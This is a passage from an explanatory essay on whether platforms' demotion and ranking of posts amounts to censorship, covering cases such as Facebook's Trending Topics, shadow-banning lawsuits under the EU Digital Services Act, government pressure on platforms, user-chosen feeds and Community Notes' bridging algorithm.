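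The two decisions are consistent if the test is whether anyone at the company dealt with the particular item. An eBay employee who helps a seller present a batch of fake perfume has probably learned something about the perfume, while an engineer who raises the weight a ranking algorithm gives to comments has learned nothing about any one video. European judges therefore look mainly for decisions about individual items, and a company can make as many decisions about general rules as it likes without losing the exemption. The test still has some of the Prodigy problem, because a company that looks closely at what it hosts may learn enough to lose the exemption. The Digital Services Act reduces this problem by providing that a company doesn't lose the exemption merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal material in good faith.

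In December 2025, the Court of Justice made the active-role test less important in its *Russmedia* decision. Someone had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classified site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The site took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the site's operator shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement under EU data protection law. It said the operator should have identified advertisements with such sensitive data before publishing them and checked who was posting them. It also held that the hosting exemption was no defence to a breach of these duties, however passive the operator had been.

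The operator's terms of use reserved a right to copy, alter and distribute advertisements for its own purposes, which the court treated as a sign that the operator wasn't just acting for its customers. Many social networks have similar terms, and their feeds use personal data far more heavily than a page of classified advertisements does. It is uncertain whether the ruling applies to social networks, because a classified site can check an advertiser's identity much more easily than Facebook can check who appears in every photo its users post. In June 2026, Masnick accused the EU's courts of making it impossible to grow European technology companies. A duty to check posts before they appear would be easier for Meta to afford than for a small rival, and it would apply whether or not either company ranked posts.

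## Why human intervention in ranking is called censorship

Suppose a nurse posts every day about the campaign to save her town's swimming pool. One week, someone at the social media company sets the software to show posts about the pool to fewer people. Her audience shrinks, but all her posts are still on her page, so she concludes that the town has lost interest.

There is a serious argument that human intervention in ranking is censorship. A handful of companies run the feeds where much of the public comes across news and opinion. A few employees can cut the audience for a lawful view overnight, and a government official can phone them to ask for this even when a court would strike down a law against that view. The intervention is also harder to notice than a book ban, which at least lets people learn that the book exists. People whose posts are demoted can't appeal or take their campaign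 elsewhere, because they don't know that anything has happened.

How worrying such a case is depends on four things:

- Who intervened. An employee with a grudge, the company's owner and a government minister have different powers, and different people can stop them.
- Whether they decided about one item or wrote a rule. Hiding the nurse's posts singles her out, while a rule that demotes all local politics affects the mayor too.
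- Whether they removed the posts or demoted them. Her followers can still look up a demoted post, if they think of looking.
- Whether they told her. If they did, she can argue with them, and so can everyone else.

### Trending Topics

In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported that contractors working on Facebook's Trending Topics, a short list of news subjects, had kept out stories popular with conservatives. According to The New Republic, the contractors had also made sure that the Black Lives Matter movement appeared on the list.

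John Thune, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation. In a letter quoted in DW's *Facebook denies anti-conservative bias* (2016), he discussed what would follow if Facebook had falsely presented the list as the result of a "neutral, objective algorithm". He called political manipulation by a supposedly neutral platform "an abuse of trust", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook tweaks ‘Trending Topics’ policy*. Much of the complaint was therefore about honesty, since a magazine with a known slant could have made the same choices without receiving a letter from the Senate.

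Facebook's general counsel, Stretch (2016), reported in *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* that the company's internal investigation had found no evidence of systematic bias. He said that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical rates", but he couldn't rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

Equal approval rates don't prove that reviewers treated conservative and liberal topics fairly. If the software proposed 100 conservative topics, of which 80 were real news, and 100 liberal ones, of which 60 were, reviewers who approved 60 of each would have rejected at least 20 good conservative topics. If the numbers were swapped, they would have rejected at least 20 good liberal ones. Facebook didn't publish the data that would show whether either happened.

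One of Facebook's rules may have mattered more than any reviewer's politics. Until July 2015, its guidance "prevented or delayed" topics that major news outlets weren't covering, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*. If conservatives relied on small websites more than liberals did, the rule would have held back their stories more often, even if every reviewer had been fair. Facebook stopped using lists of outlets to judge topics.

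In August 2016 Facebook dismissed the section's editors and gave most of their work to software. The company explained in *Search FYI* that its team would now make "fewer individual decisions about topics". Within days the list featured a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. Some weeks later, Fortune (2016) reported that the list had also promoted a hoax site's claim that explosives brought down the World Trade Center.

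The Kelly story was a failure of human editors as well as software, though people usually blame only the software. Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016) reports that human editors still screened the topics, and that Facebook said they had mistaken the story for a real one. Facebook had got rid of the staff whose political judgement people distrusted, but it still needed somebody who could recognise a hoax.

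The best-known quarrel over Facebook's curators was about its Trending section, which closed in June 2018. According to Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, the section was available in only five countries and supplied less than 1.5% of news publishers' clicks from Facebook.

### Posts close to the line

Demotion affects far more posts. In May 2018 Facebook said it would demote some posts that were misleading or sensational but broke no rules. In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which nearly broke its rules, and fewer videos that spread harmful falsehoods, such as miracle cures for serious illnesses or claims that the earth is flat.

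*Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how this works. YouTube pays people to rate sample videos and trains software to imitate their ratings. The software can then exclude a video from the candidates, rank it lower, or do either for only some users. YouTube said that Americans' viewing of this material through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%. Outsiders can hardly check that figure, because YouTube also decides which videos count.

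Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook demoted these posts instead of changing the rules to ban them because, wherever it drew the line, people engaged more with posts that came close to it, even when they said afterwards that they disliked them. He argued that a ban would only shift that engagement to posts near the new line. Gillespie isn't convinced. Platform employees gave him a less noble reason: demoting a post is politically safer than deleting it, because deletion brings accusations of censorship.

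That caution makes penalties harder to detect. Users can see when a post has been removed, but they can't tell a demotion that halves its audience from an ordinary bad week. Paddy Leerssen, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, calls this "a type of reverse proportionality", because companies apply the least visible sanction to the most doubtful cases. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, uses "shadow banning" for any such penalty that its target can't detect. Companies have denied the practice by defining it more narrowly. In 2018 Twitter said that it didn't shadow ban, but it defined the term as making posts undiscoverable to everyone except their author, so its denial didn't rule out ranking posts lower.

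Defenders of demotion often quote the researcher Renée DiResta's slogan that free speech is not free reach. They are correct that nobody has a right to appear in strangers' feeds. A user who looks at 100 posts can't see posts from a thousand people, so a general right to amplification would be impossible to honour.

But people can object to the reason they were denied something even if they had no right to it. No applicant has a right to a particular job, yet an applicant rejected for being Catholic has good reason to complain. The nurse has no right to be third in anyone's feed, but she can still object if the company moved her down because it wanted the pool to close.

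The slogan is also more convincing when posts are hidden from strangers than when they are hidden from followers. Someone who follows the nurse has asked to see her posts, so hiding them overrides the reader's wishes as well as hers. When Twitter demoted misleading posts about vaccines in 2020, it said that the author's followers would still see them. This is milder than hiding posts from everyone, but on an app like TikTok, where most viewing comes from recommendations, it would still remove most of the author's audience.

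In October 2023, Meta dropped its rule of demoting borderline posts for everyone in favour of personalised ranking, according to the change log of its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. In *Types of Content We Demote*, the company says it makes profanity, gore and "borderline hate speech" less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". Personalised demotion is harder to call censorship, because Meta can say it is following the reader's wishes. But Meta still decides what counts as borderline hate speech and predicts who would prefer not to see it, and the speaker knows no more than before.

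### Two people who found out

In autumn 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, used X to criticise an EU proposal for detecting images of child abuse. Other users told him that his account no longer appeared in X's search suggestions. He wrote to X several times and got a general statement of policy. In January 2024 X's lawyers admitted that his posts about the proposal had triggered a restriction, which the company had lifted after a review. X's software had apparently misidentified him as someone spreading such images.

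An Amsterdam court ruled for Mekić in July 2024. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it restricts the visibility of their posts. X argued that being discoverable wasn't an essential part of the service. The judge replied that search mattered because Mekić had about 20,000 followers on a platform with about 64 million users. He won $1.87, the share of his subscription for the days when X had hidden him. In April 2026, an appeal court ordered X to give him extensive access to his personal data (Digital Policy Alert, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*, 2026).

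In early 2021 Meta cited hate speech and other violations when it cut the reach of a Facebook page belonging to Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament. Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, reports that the Ghent appeal court found most of the deleted posts it examined did break Facebook's standards. The court still held the secret demotion unlawful, because software had imposed it without human involvement and he had no way to contest it. Meta hadn't restricted his paid advertising, and he had been buying ads to reach his own followers. The court awarded him about €27,000.

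He also claimed that the demotion had continued after 2021, since his reach had never recovered. Meta answered that it had reduced such content across the platform that year, and the court found this persuasive. So a politician with lawyers and his own traffic figures couldn't prove that his reach was still low because Meta was punishing him, rather than because it had changed everyone's feed.

Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) argues that a duty to give reasons mostly helps trolls, who learn what triggered the filter and try again. This is a real drawback, particularly with spammers, for whom the Act makes a limited exception. Florida and Texas have passed laws imposing similar duties. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Moody v. NetChoice*, one appeals court thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would discourage platforms from moderating at all, while another thought platforms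 need only expand their existing complaints process. Mekić's case suggests that at least a bare notice is justified despite this drawback. The restriction on his account was a mistake, and X corrected it only because he kept asking.

### Owners

Few people can say who at a platform decided to demote a post. An owner who intervenes is easier to name.

On 12 February 2023, a tweet by President Biden about the Super Bowl got about 29 million views, and one by Elon Musk got about 9 million, although Musk had over three times as many followers. The newsletter Platformer reported in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* that Musk's cousin James asked Twitter's engineers at 2:36 the next morning for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". It also reported that about 80 engineers worked on the problem and that the software then multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by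 1,000.

Multiplying a tweet's score by 1,000 doesn't mean it gets a thousand times as many views, but it can still lift the tweet above most others. A score of 0.01 would become 10, far above the scores of the puppy or the pool.

*Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee, whom he said the company would sue. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* quotes him as saying that his figures over six months showed no boost and that the site had briefly had a bug. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) reports that data from Queensland University of Technology appeared to support Platformer's account. A deliberate boost would produce a sudden rise in one man's views, but a bug could also cause one. The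 documents and what employees told Platformer are stronger evidence, and they make its account more likely than Musk's.

Boosting one account is somewhat different from silencing another, because the loss is spread across everyone else. If Musk takes one place in every hundred, everyone else loses about 1% of their audience, which nobody would notice, whereas the nurse lost nearly all of hers. But an owner who can boost an account can usually silence one too, and Musk's case shows that the staff may not be able to refuse.

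In January 2023, Forbes reported that TikTok employees could "heat" a video, pushing it into For You feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. According to internal documents, heated videos made up 1–2% of daily views. TikTok replied that promoted videos were about 0.002% of the videos in people's feeds. Both figures could be right if the first is a share of views and the second a share of videos. In that case, a heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one. TikTok used heating mainly to attract celebrities and businesses, though some employees used it for their friends and themselves. This is favouritism rather than censorship, but few viewers would have guessed that a person had picked the video.

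In January 2026 a group of investors took over most of TikTok's American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, kept just under 20%. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump. Within days, users complained that videos criticising immigration agents were getting no views, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre.

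The complaints don't show whether a power failure or deliberate filtering was to blame. A power failure would have affected non-political videos too, but people who posted those had little reason to suspect Larry Ellison of suppressing them, so political users would have complained most either way. An investigator would have to compare political and other uploads from the same hours to find the cause. The new company also planned to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, so some change in what people saw was likely even if nobody meant to favour anyone.

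At Meta, the owner's involvement seems to be more routine. An internal Facebook memo describes senior executives, sometimes including Zuckerberg, making the final decision about whether a prominent post broke the rules. A newspaper owner who made decisions like these would be acting as the paper's editor.

### Meta changes its mind

On 7 January 2025 Meta's new head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, adopted the critics' word when he wrote that the company had been "limiting legitimate political debate and censoring too much trivial content". He estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, stopped demoting posts that fact-checkers had marked false, loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and began recommending more political posts.

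Daring Fireball (2025), a technology blog, complained that admitting mistakes without naming them was little more than a change of mood. FIRE, a free speech group, welcomed the changes and argued for narrow, clear rules that moderators can apply consistently. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, warned that gaps in moderation had caused harm before and noted that Donald Trump would take office in less than two weeks.

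The early results partly supported each side. Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, while bullying and violent content rose slightly. A company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals whatever its rules are, so the drop in mistakes isn't good evidence that Meta's judgement improved.

Undoing a demotion is also an intervention in ranking. Facebook had pushed down political posts since 2021. When it stopped, users who wrote those posts could see the change as restoring reach they should have had, while users who had enjoyed a feed without politics could say that Zuckerberg had just put politics into it.

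Defenders of all these companies also reply that private editing is itself free speech. In Reason's *Free Speech and Private Power*, the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that the First Amendment sharply limits the government's power to restrict misinformation. People therefore rely on newspapers, journals and publishers to screen it out, and a platform that tries to do the same deserves the same protection. A majority of the Supreme Court took much the same view in *Moody* when it considered Texas's ban on "de-boosting".

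The legal right to edit is a strong reply to a state that wants to take over the ranking, but a weak one to the nurse, because it doesn't show that someone edited fairly or was right to hide the editing. A local newspaper may legally throw away every letter about the pool, but its readers can still call that disgraceful.

### When officials ask

A company's editing is no longer private if a government directs it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed an old rule that officials may try to persuade a company to drop somebody's speech but may not coerce the company into doing so. Persuasion is hard to tell from a threat, particularly when the official making the request also regulates the company.

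*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, seemed to be the test case. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's contacts with platforms about the pandemic and elections. White House officials had pressed Facebook for months about posts on vaccines. In 2021 Facebook told them it was reducing the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination but weren't false. This is very close to what critics of demotion fear most, because the posts were lawful and often true, and the people who wrote them didn't know they had been demoted.

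The Court ruled by six votes to three that the plaintiffs couldn't sue. It didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful, though people sometimes cite *Murthy* as a finding that the government did nothing wrong. Because the plaintiffs had asked for an order against future pressure, they had to show that officials were likely to cause restrictions on their own posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they hadn't. Platforms had started restricting such posts before many of the contacts, and had their own reasons. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that one plaintiff, a health activist named Jill Hines, had shown enough, and that the officials' conduct was "blatantly unconstitutional".

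The ruling makes secret demotion particularly hard to challenge, because plaintiffs must trace a restriction to an official, and they can't do that if they can't tell they were restricted.

In an August 2024 letter to a congressional committee, Zuckerberg said that the pressure had been wrong and that he regretted not objecting more openly, but also that the decisions had been Meta's own. He admitted that Facebook shouldn't have demoted a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020 while it waited for fact-checkers. That demotion was at least public, because a Facebook spokesman announced it the same day. Zuckerberg was writing to a Republican chairman ten weeks before an election, so he had some reason to say what the chairman wanted to hear.

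Pressure can come from Republicans too. When reporters asked Trump in January 2025 whether Meta had changed its policies because of his threats against Zuckerberg, he answered, "Probably." That October, his attorney general announced that Facebook, after contact from the Justice Department, had removed a group that tracked immigration agents in Chicago. She said people had used the group to target agents. Anyone who objected to the Biden White House's emails has at least as much reason to ask what the Justice Department told Facebook.

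The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" in February 2025. It invited users to complain if a platform had denied or degraded their access to a service because of what they said, and gave shadow banning as an example. In June 2025 it let two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on condition that they didn't steer advertisers away from publishers because of the publishers' politics.

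The commission has a strong case if a company promises not to demote political views and secretly does so, because that deceives customers. This is the legal version of Thune's complaint about Trending Topics. Its case is much weaker if it objects to the demotion itself. An agency that presses companies to promote views they would rather not promote is also trying to change what people see, and this is government action even if the agency calls the old ranking censorship.

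American officials also accuse Europe of censorship. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen technology companies that weakening Americans' freedom of speech to satisfy European or British law might break American law. In December the European Commission fined X €120 million. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

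The fine is a poor example of censorship because it concerned misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, and didn't punish X for leaving any post up. The critics have a better case against the Act's requirement that the largest platforms reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public debate, which a cautious company could read as a reason to demote heated but lawful opinions. They can also point to the letter Breton sent Musk in August 2024, which warned about the risk of amplifying harmful content just before Musk interviewed Trump, then a candidate, on X. The Commission said that it hadn't agreed to the letter's timing or wording, but the warning still came from an official with power over the company.

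In May 2026, Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into X over alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). They want judges to place Musk, who failed to appear for questioning in April, under formal investigation. The investigation does not establish that anyone manipulated the ranking. If Musk did secretly bias X's feed, French voters have an interest in knowing. But prosecutors who decide which bias is criminal would be judging how a private company arranges political speech, and they would need to be very careful not to punish the company for its politics.

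### When deleting is cheaper

Governments can lead companies to delete lawful posts, without asking them to, by making them liable for unlawful ones. Suppose a dentist's lawyer tells a platform that a patient's angry review is libellous. The company thinks there is a 1% chance that a court would agree, which would cost it $50,000. Keeping the review therefore has an expected cost of $500, before legal fees, and the review earns the company a few cents. The company deletes it, despite being 99% sure that it is lawful. Most of the loss falls on the patient and the dentist's future customers, and the company doesn't count that loss when it decides.

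In a very small experiment in 2004, Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom put a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli on sites at ten internet providers. The copyright had expired long before. She then complained to the providers from a free email address, in the name of an invented society. Seven of the ten took the text down, even though the complaint was baseless.

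A larger study, published in 2024 by the Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube pages in France, Germany and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them, depending on the country and platform, were legal, so the deletion of a comment in these countries doesn't imply that it broke the law. Liability did not necessarily cause all those deletions, because companies and page owners also delete lawful comments for being spam or abuse.

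Liability for ranking would have a similar effect through demotion. If a company were liable for every choking video its software recommended to a child, as Nylah Anderson's mother argued that TikTok should be, its safest policy would be to recommend nothing that mentions choking. Hardly anyone would then see the dangerous videos, or a paediatrician's video warning parents about them, even though the warning would still be on the site.

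Leerssen draws a related lesson from Mekić's case. The EU proposal that Mekić criticised would have given companies stronger duties to detect images of abuse, and software meant to detect such material had already hidden his criticism. One mistake doesn't establish an error rate, but heavier duties usually lead to stricter filters, which catch more innocent people. A legislature may reasonably accept some of that to protect children, but it should count the harm to those people even when they never find out what happened to them.

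### Aims and side effects

Companies often answer the charge of censorship by saying that there is no untouched ranking for engineers to restore. As Gillespie puts it, there is no "normal" reach to compare the nurse's with.

Leerssen partly answers this by arguing that if a company applies a penalty separately from the engagement score, it can tell the nurse whether it penalised her, even if nobody can say how many viewers she lost as a result. Leerssen accepts that the engagement score isn't neutral either, since Facebook's change to the angry reaction also pushed down certain kinds of post.

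The reply is therefore correct, but it doesn't support the further conclusion some people draw, that because every ranking favours something, favouring a viewpoint on purpose is no worse than favouring one by accident.

A ranking rule that gives heavy weight to comments might bury the nurse's posts against closing the pool, because she writes calmly and nobody argues with her. She could attract comments by asking her readers a question or picking a fight with the mayor, and her opponents would face the same rule. But if the software penalises opposition to the closure, she can escape the penalty only by changing her mind. If the pool campaign learned to attract comments, an engineer who wanted more of them would have no reason to act, while someone who wanted the campaign to fail would find another way to hide it, and might well do the same to the next campaign.

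American law makes a similar distinction for governments. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the law helped the draft run properly and wasn't aimed at protest. A law that banned burning draft cards only when it was done in protest would almost certainly have been struck down. Companies aren't bound by that rule, but the reason for it applies to them too.

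Accidental suppression can still do far more damage than deliberate suppression. A spiteful employee might hide one nurse's posts for a weekend, while a badly chosen weight could keep thousands of calm campaigners out of sight for years. We can use the intent to judge the person who decided and how far to trust them next time, but not to work out how many people lost their audience.

It can be hard to tell which kind a given rule is. Facebook used to demote links to websites that got a disproportionate share of their traffic from Facebook. The rule didn't mention politics, but publishers with large Facebook audiences would understandably worry about it, and The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, described it as perhaps the most controversial in its category. Meta dropped it in July 2025. A good test of such a rule is whether the company would have kept it if the other side had lost more readers.

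The *Wall Street Journal* described something like this test in October 2020. It reported that in late 2017 Facebook was planning to show people less news, and that its policy executives feared the change would hurt right-wing sites such as the Daily Wire most. Engineers altered the plan so that left-wing sites such as *Mother Jones* lost more than they would have under the original, and Zuckerberg approved the result. Facebook denied that it had meant to affect particular publishers. If the report is right, the original plan would have hurt conservatives by accident, while the revised one hurt *Mother Jones* because somebody had looked at the political effect and adjusted it. The executives may sincerely have believed they were making the change fair, but the editors of *Mother Jones* had a better reason to complain of censorship than the Daily Wire would have had under the original plan.

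## Whether ranking can be changed without picking which views win

Even if every ranking favours something, changing one on purpose can look like censorship. Reformers have suggested letting users choose the ranking, rewarding posts that people on opposite sides both approve of, or restricting features such as resharing and autoplay for all posts alike. None of these changes requires an employee to decide whether a nurse's campaign to save a swimming pool deserves a bigger audience than the mayor's plan to close it, but somebody still has to design each one.

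### Telling users and letting them switch

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why (article reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). If platforms offer several rankings, they must let users switch between them easily in the same place where the posts appear.

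Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer a version of each of their recommender systems that doesn't use profiling. A service counts as very large if about a tenth of the EU's population uses it each month. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of very large services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

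Explaining a ranking doesn't change it. A company could probably satisfy Article 27 by saying that replies matter more than likes, without saying whether they count twice or 27 times as much. The duty to explain does help with the fourth test of an editorial decision, whether others can hold someone to account. If the nurse knows that comments count heavily, she can object to the rule.

Article 38 changes what people see only if they switch off personalised ranking. During negotiations over the Act, Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament, proposed that platforms turn it off by default, but her proposal failed, according to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*. California's SB 976 sets a similar default, but only for minors.

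Companies that earn more from the personalised feed have little reason to make the non-personalised one easy to find. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had been returning users to the personalised feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) explains that the court called this a "dark pattern", because having to choose repeatedly wears people down. By contrast, Meta's auditors at EY had found the controls "directly and easily accessible", according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026).

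According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), Meta told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them for most Dutch users in about three months. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta had stopped contesting the breach in that appeal, but it still denied the breach and planned to argue the point in separate proceedings. Meta now seems to comply, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), but it has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

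The company also designs the alternative, because Article 38 only restricts what that feed may use. On YouTube, users can get it only by switching off their watch history and losing the record of what they have seen, according to EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026). The account setup screens don't mention the option.

### How many people switch

Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for a contractor to find out how often people use these controls. In a survey of 6,217 people in six countries, about 20% said they would opt out of personalised recommendations, though more people usually say they will change a setting than do. On X, where the two feeds sit side by side, about a quarter of the Americans in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the chronological one, but they were volunteers and may not be typical. I suspect that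 a fifth or a quarter of users is near the upper limit for opting out, and that far fewer do so when the control is hard to find.

People who stay with the personalised feed don't necessarily prefer it. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The low opt-in figure was therefore weak evidence of what people wanted. Staying with a feed is somewhat better evidence of a preference, since people use it every day and find out whether they like it, but many of them have never tried the alternative.

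Australia is consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off, which is closer to asking people to choose with no default. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objects that without ranking, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction falls too, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. He says a chronological feed fills with companies, brands and publishers.

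Social Media Today quotes Mosseri's account of Instagram's own tests of a feed limited to followed accounts. Some people were happy with it and others forgot they were in it, but on average people used Instagram less and reported being less satisfied. That average is no reason to refuse the feed to people who want it, just as a restaurant should still offer vegans a vegan menu even though average satisfaction would probably fall if every customer were given it. Mosseri's better argument is that people who use the app less send fewer likes and messages, so their friends start using it less as well.

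Another possible reason few people switch is that their recommended feed already includes posts from accounts they follow. In an interview study, *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), participants were less likely to open the "Follow" page for this reason.

A newest-first feed fails the content test, so the company has largely stopped editing for anyone who switches to it. The company still decides what most other people see, because it chooses the default.

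### Feeds made by other users

Bluesky lets users replace its ranking with somebody else's. It introduced custom feeds in May 2023, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). When a user opens one, Bluesky sends her identifier to software that the feed's creator controls, and that software returns a ranked list of posts. *Paper Skygest* explains that Bluesky places no constraints on the list. Scholars call such outside services "middleware".

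*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them. Likes are the nearest thing to a count of subscribers, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. All the feeds together had about 1.3 million likes, when the researchers found 31.8 million active accounts. So at most about 4% of accounts had liked a custom feed, and fewer if some people had liked several. People can use a feed without liking it, so the share who use one could be higher. People who try a feed often stop using it. About half of the people who got past the introductory notices on the academic feed in *Paper Skygest* hardly returned after the first week.

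Most of the feed creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed rely on keywords, but some choose content much as a newspaper editor would. One runs a news feed limited to a vetted list of organisations. Another shows art by people with few followers and bans AI-generated images. A third described the job as being "the librarian behind the desk".

These creators pass the four tests more clearly than Facebook does, since they select posts by content, based on their view of what belongs in the feed, and users who disagree can leave. Custom feeds therefore add editors rather than remove editing, but they are still a good answer to the charge of censorship. If one creator hides the nurse's posts about the pool, another can show them, or the nurse can start her own feed, whereas on Facebook she can only complain to the one company that runs it.

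The answer is weaker if hardly anyone opens the other feeds. The people who create those feeds are mostly unpaid hobbyists who can't get Bluesky's data on what users do. They also depend on a few tools, one of which, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024.

European courts may give companies a reason to offer this sort of choice. In September 2026 a Frankfurt court held Meta liable for scam content, partly because its feed algorithms gave it control over distribution. The court distinguished services that "essentially leave the selection of displayed content to their users", citing Mastodon and Bluesky as examples. In *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, Hof (2026) points out that the court wrongly believed Bluesky's feeds were purely chronological, and argues that a user who picks an algorithm has made a choice too. The court hasn't decided whether that choice is enough, and the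 argument is weakest for a user who has never left the default.

### Asking the feed in words

Some platforms now let people describe the feed they want. Instagram began testing a control called Your Algorithm for its Reels videos in October 2025 and later extended it to the Explore page and the main feed, according to Social Media Today. The control lists the topics Instagram has inferred a user likes, and the user can remove topics or add new ones. Mosseri has said that the control will also accept "moods, vibes, or content types", according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*. On Threads, Meta's rival to X, users can write a public post that starts with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of for the next three days.

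There is a good philosophical case for such controls. Brown borrows Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what we want and what we want to want. The man trying to give up gambling wants to watch betting videos but wishes he didn't, and a written request lets him act on that wish.

Software also has to interpret requests made in words. If the nurse's neighbour asks for less politics, the software has to classify a campaign about a swimming pool as political or not. If it classifies the campaign as political, the nurse loses a reader who might have been glad to hear about the pool. The company trained or selected the model that makes this classification, so it still influences what the neighbour's request covers.

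Users may also have trouble telling whether the control works. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing made people more satisfied, and other research in which people didn't notice the large effects of controls that worked. They list "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems. Social Media Today's writer expects people won't use Your Algorithm. Instagram seems aware of the difficulty, since The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that Mosseri showed prototypes in June 2026 that would open the control with a gesture in the feed.

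### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Even with all these controls, most people still get the default ranking. Bridging-based ranking, a term the technologist Aviv Ovadya popularised in 2022, would change that default by favouring material approved of by people who usually disagree with each other.

The best-known working example is Community Notes on X, which chooses notes and not posts. Volunteers write short notes to add context to posts that may mislead, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software then looks for numbers that best predict all those ratings with this formula:

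predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The constant reflects how generous ratings are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this person is. The software estimates viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without labels for left or right. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoint scores is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating, while opposite sides give a negative product and a lower prediction. The note term is the remaining approval, which viewpoint doesn't explain. A note normally has to reach about 0.40 on that term before X shows it to everyone.

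Suppose the mayor posts that the pool loses £2 million a year, and two volunteers write notes. In note A, one volunteer writes that the mayor is lying again so that a friend can buy the land. In note B, the other links to the council's accounts, which show a loss of £400,000. Ninety of the 100 raters want to keep the pool and have a viewpoint of 1. The other ten want to close it and have a viewpoint of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the constant and the rater term add up to 0.2 for every rater.

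| | Helpful, say pool supporters | Helpful, say opponents | Helpful, say all raters | Note viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A (the mayor is lying) | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B (the accounts) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for a supporter and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for an opponent, which matches how they voted. For note B, it predicts 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for both. Note A would win a simple vote by 90% to 80%, but only note B clears the threshold.

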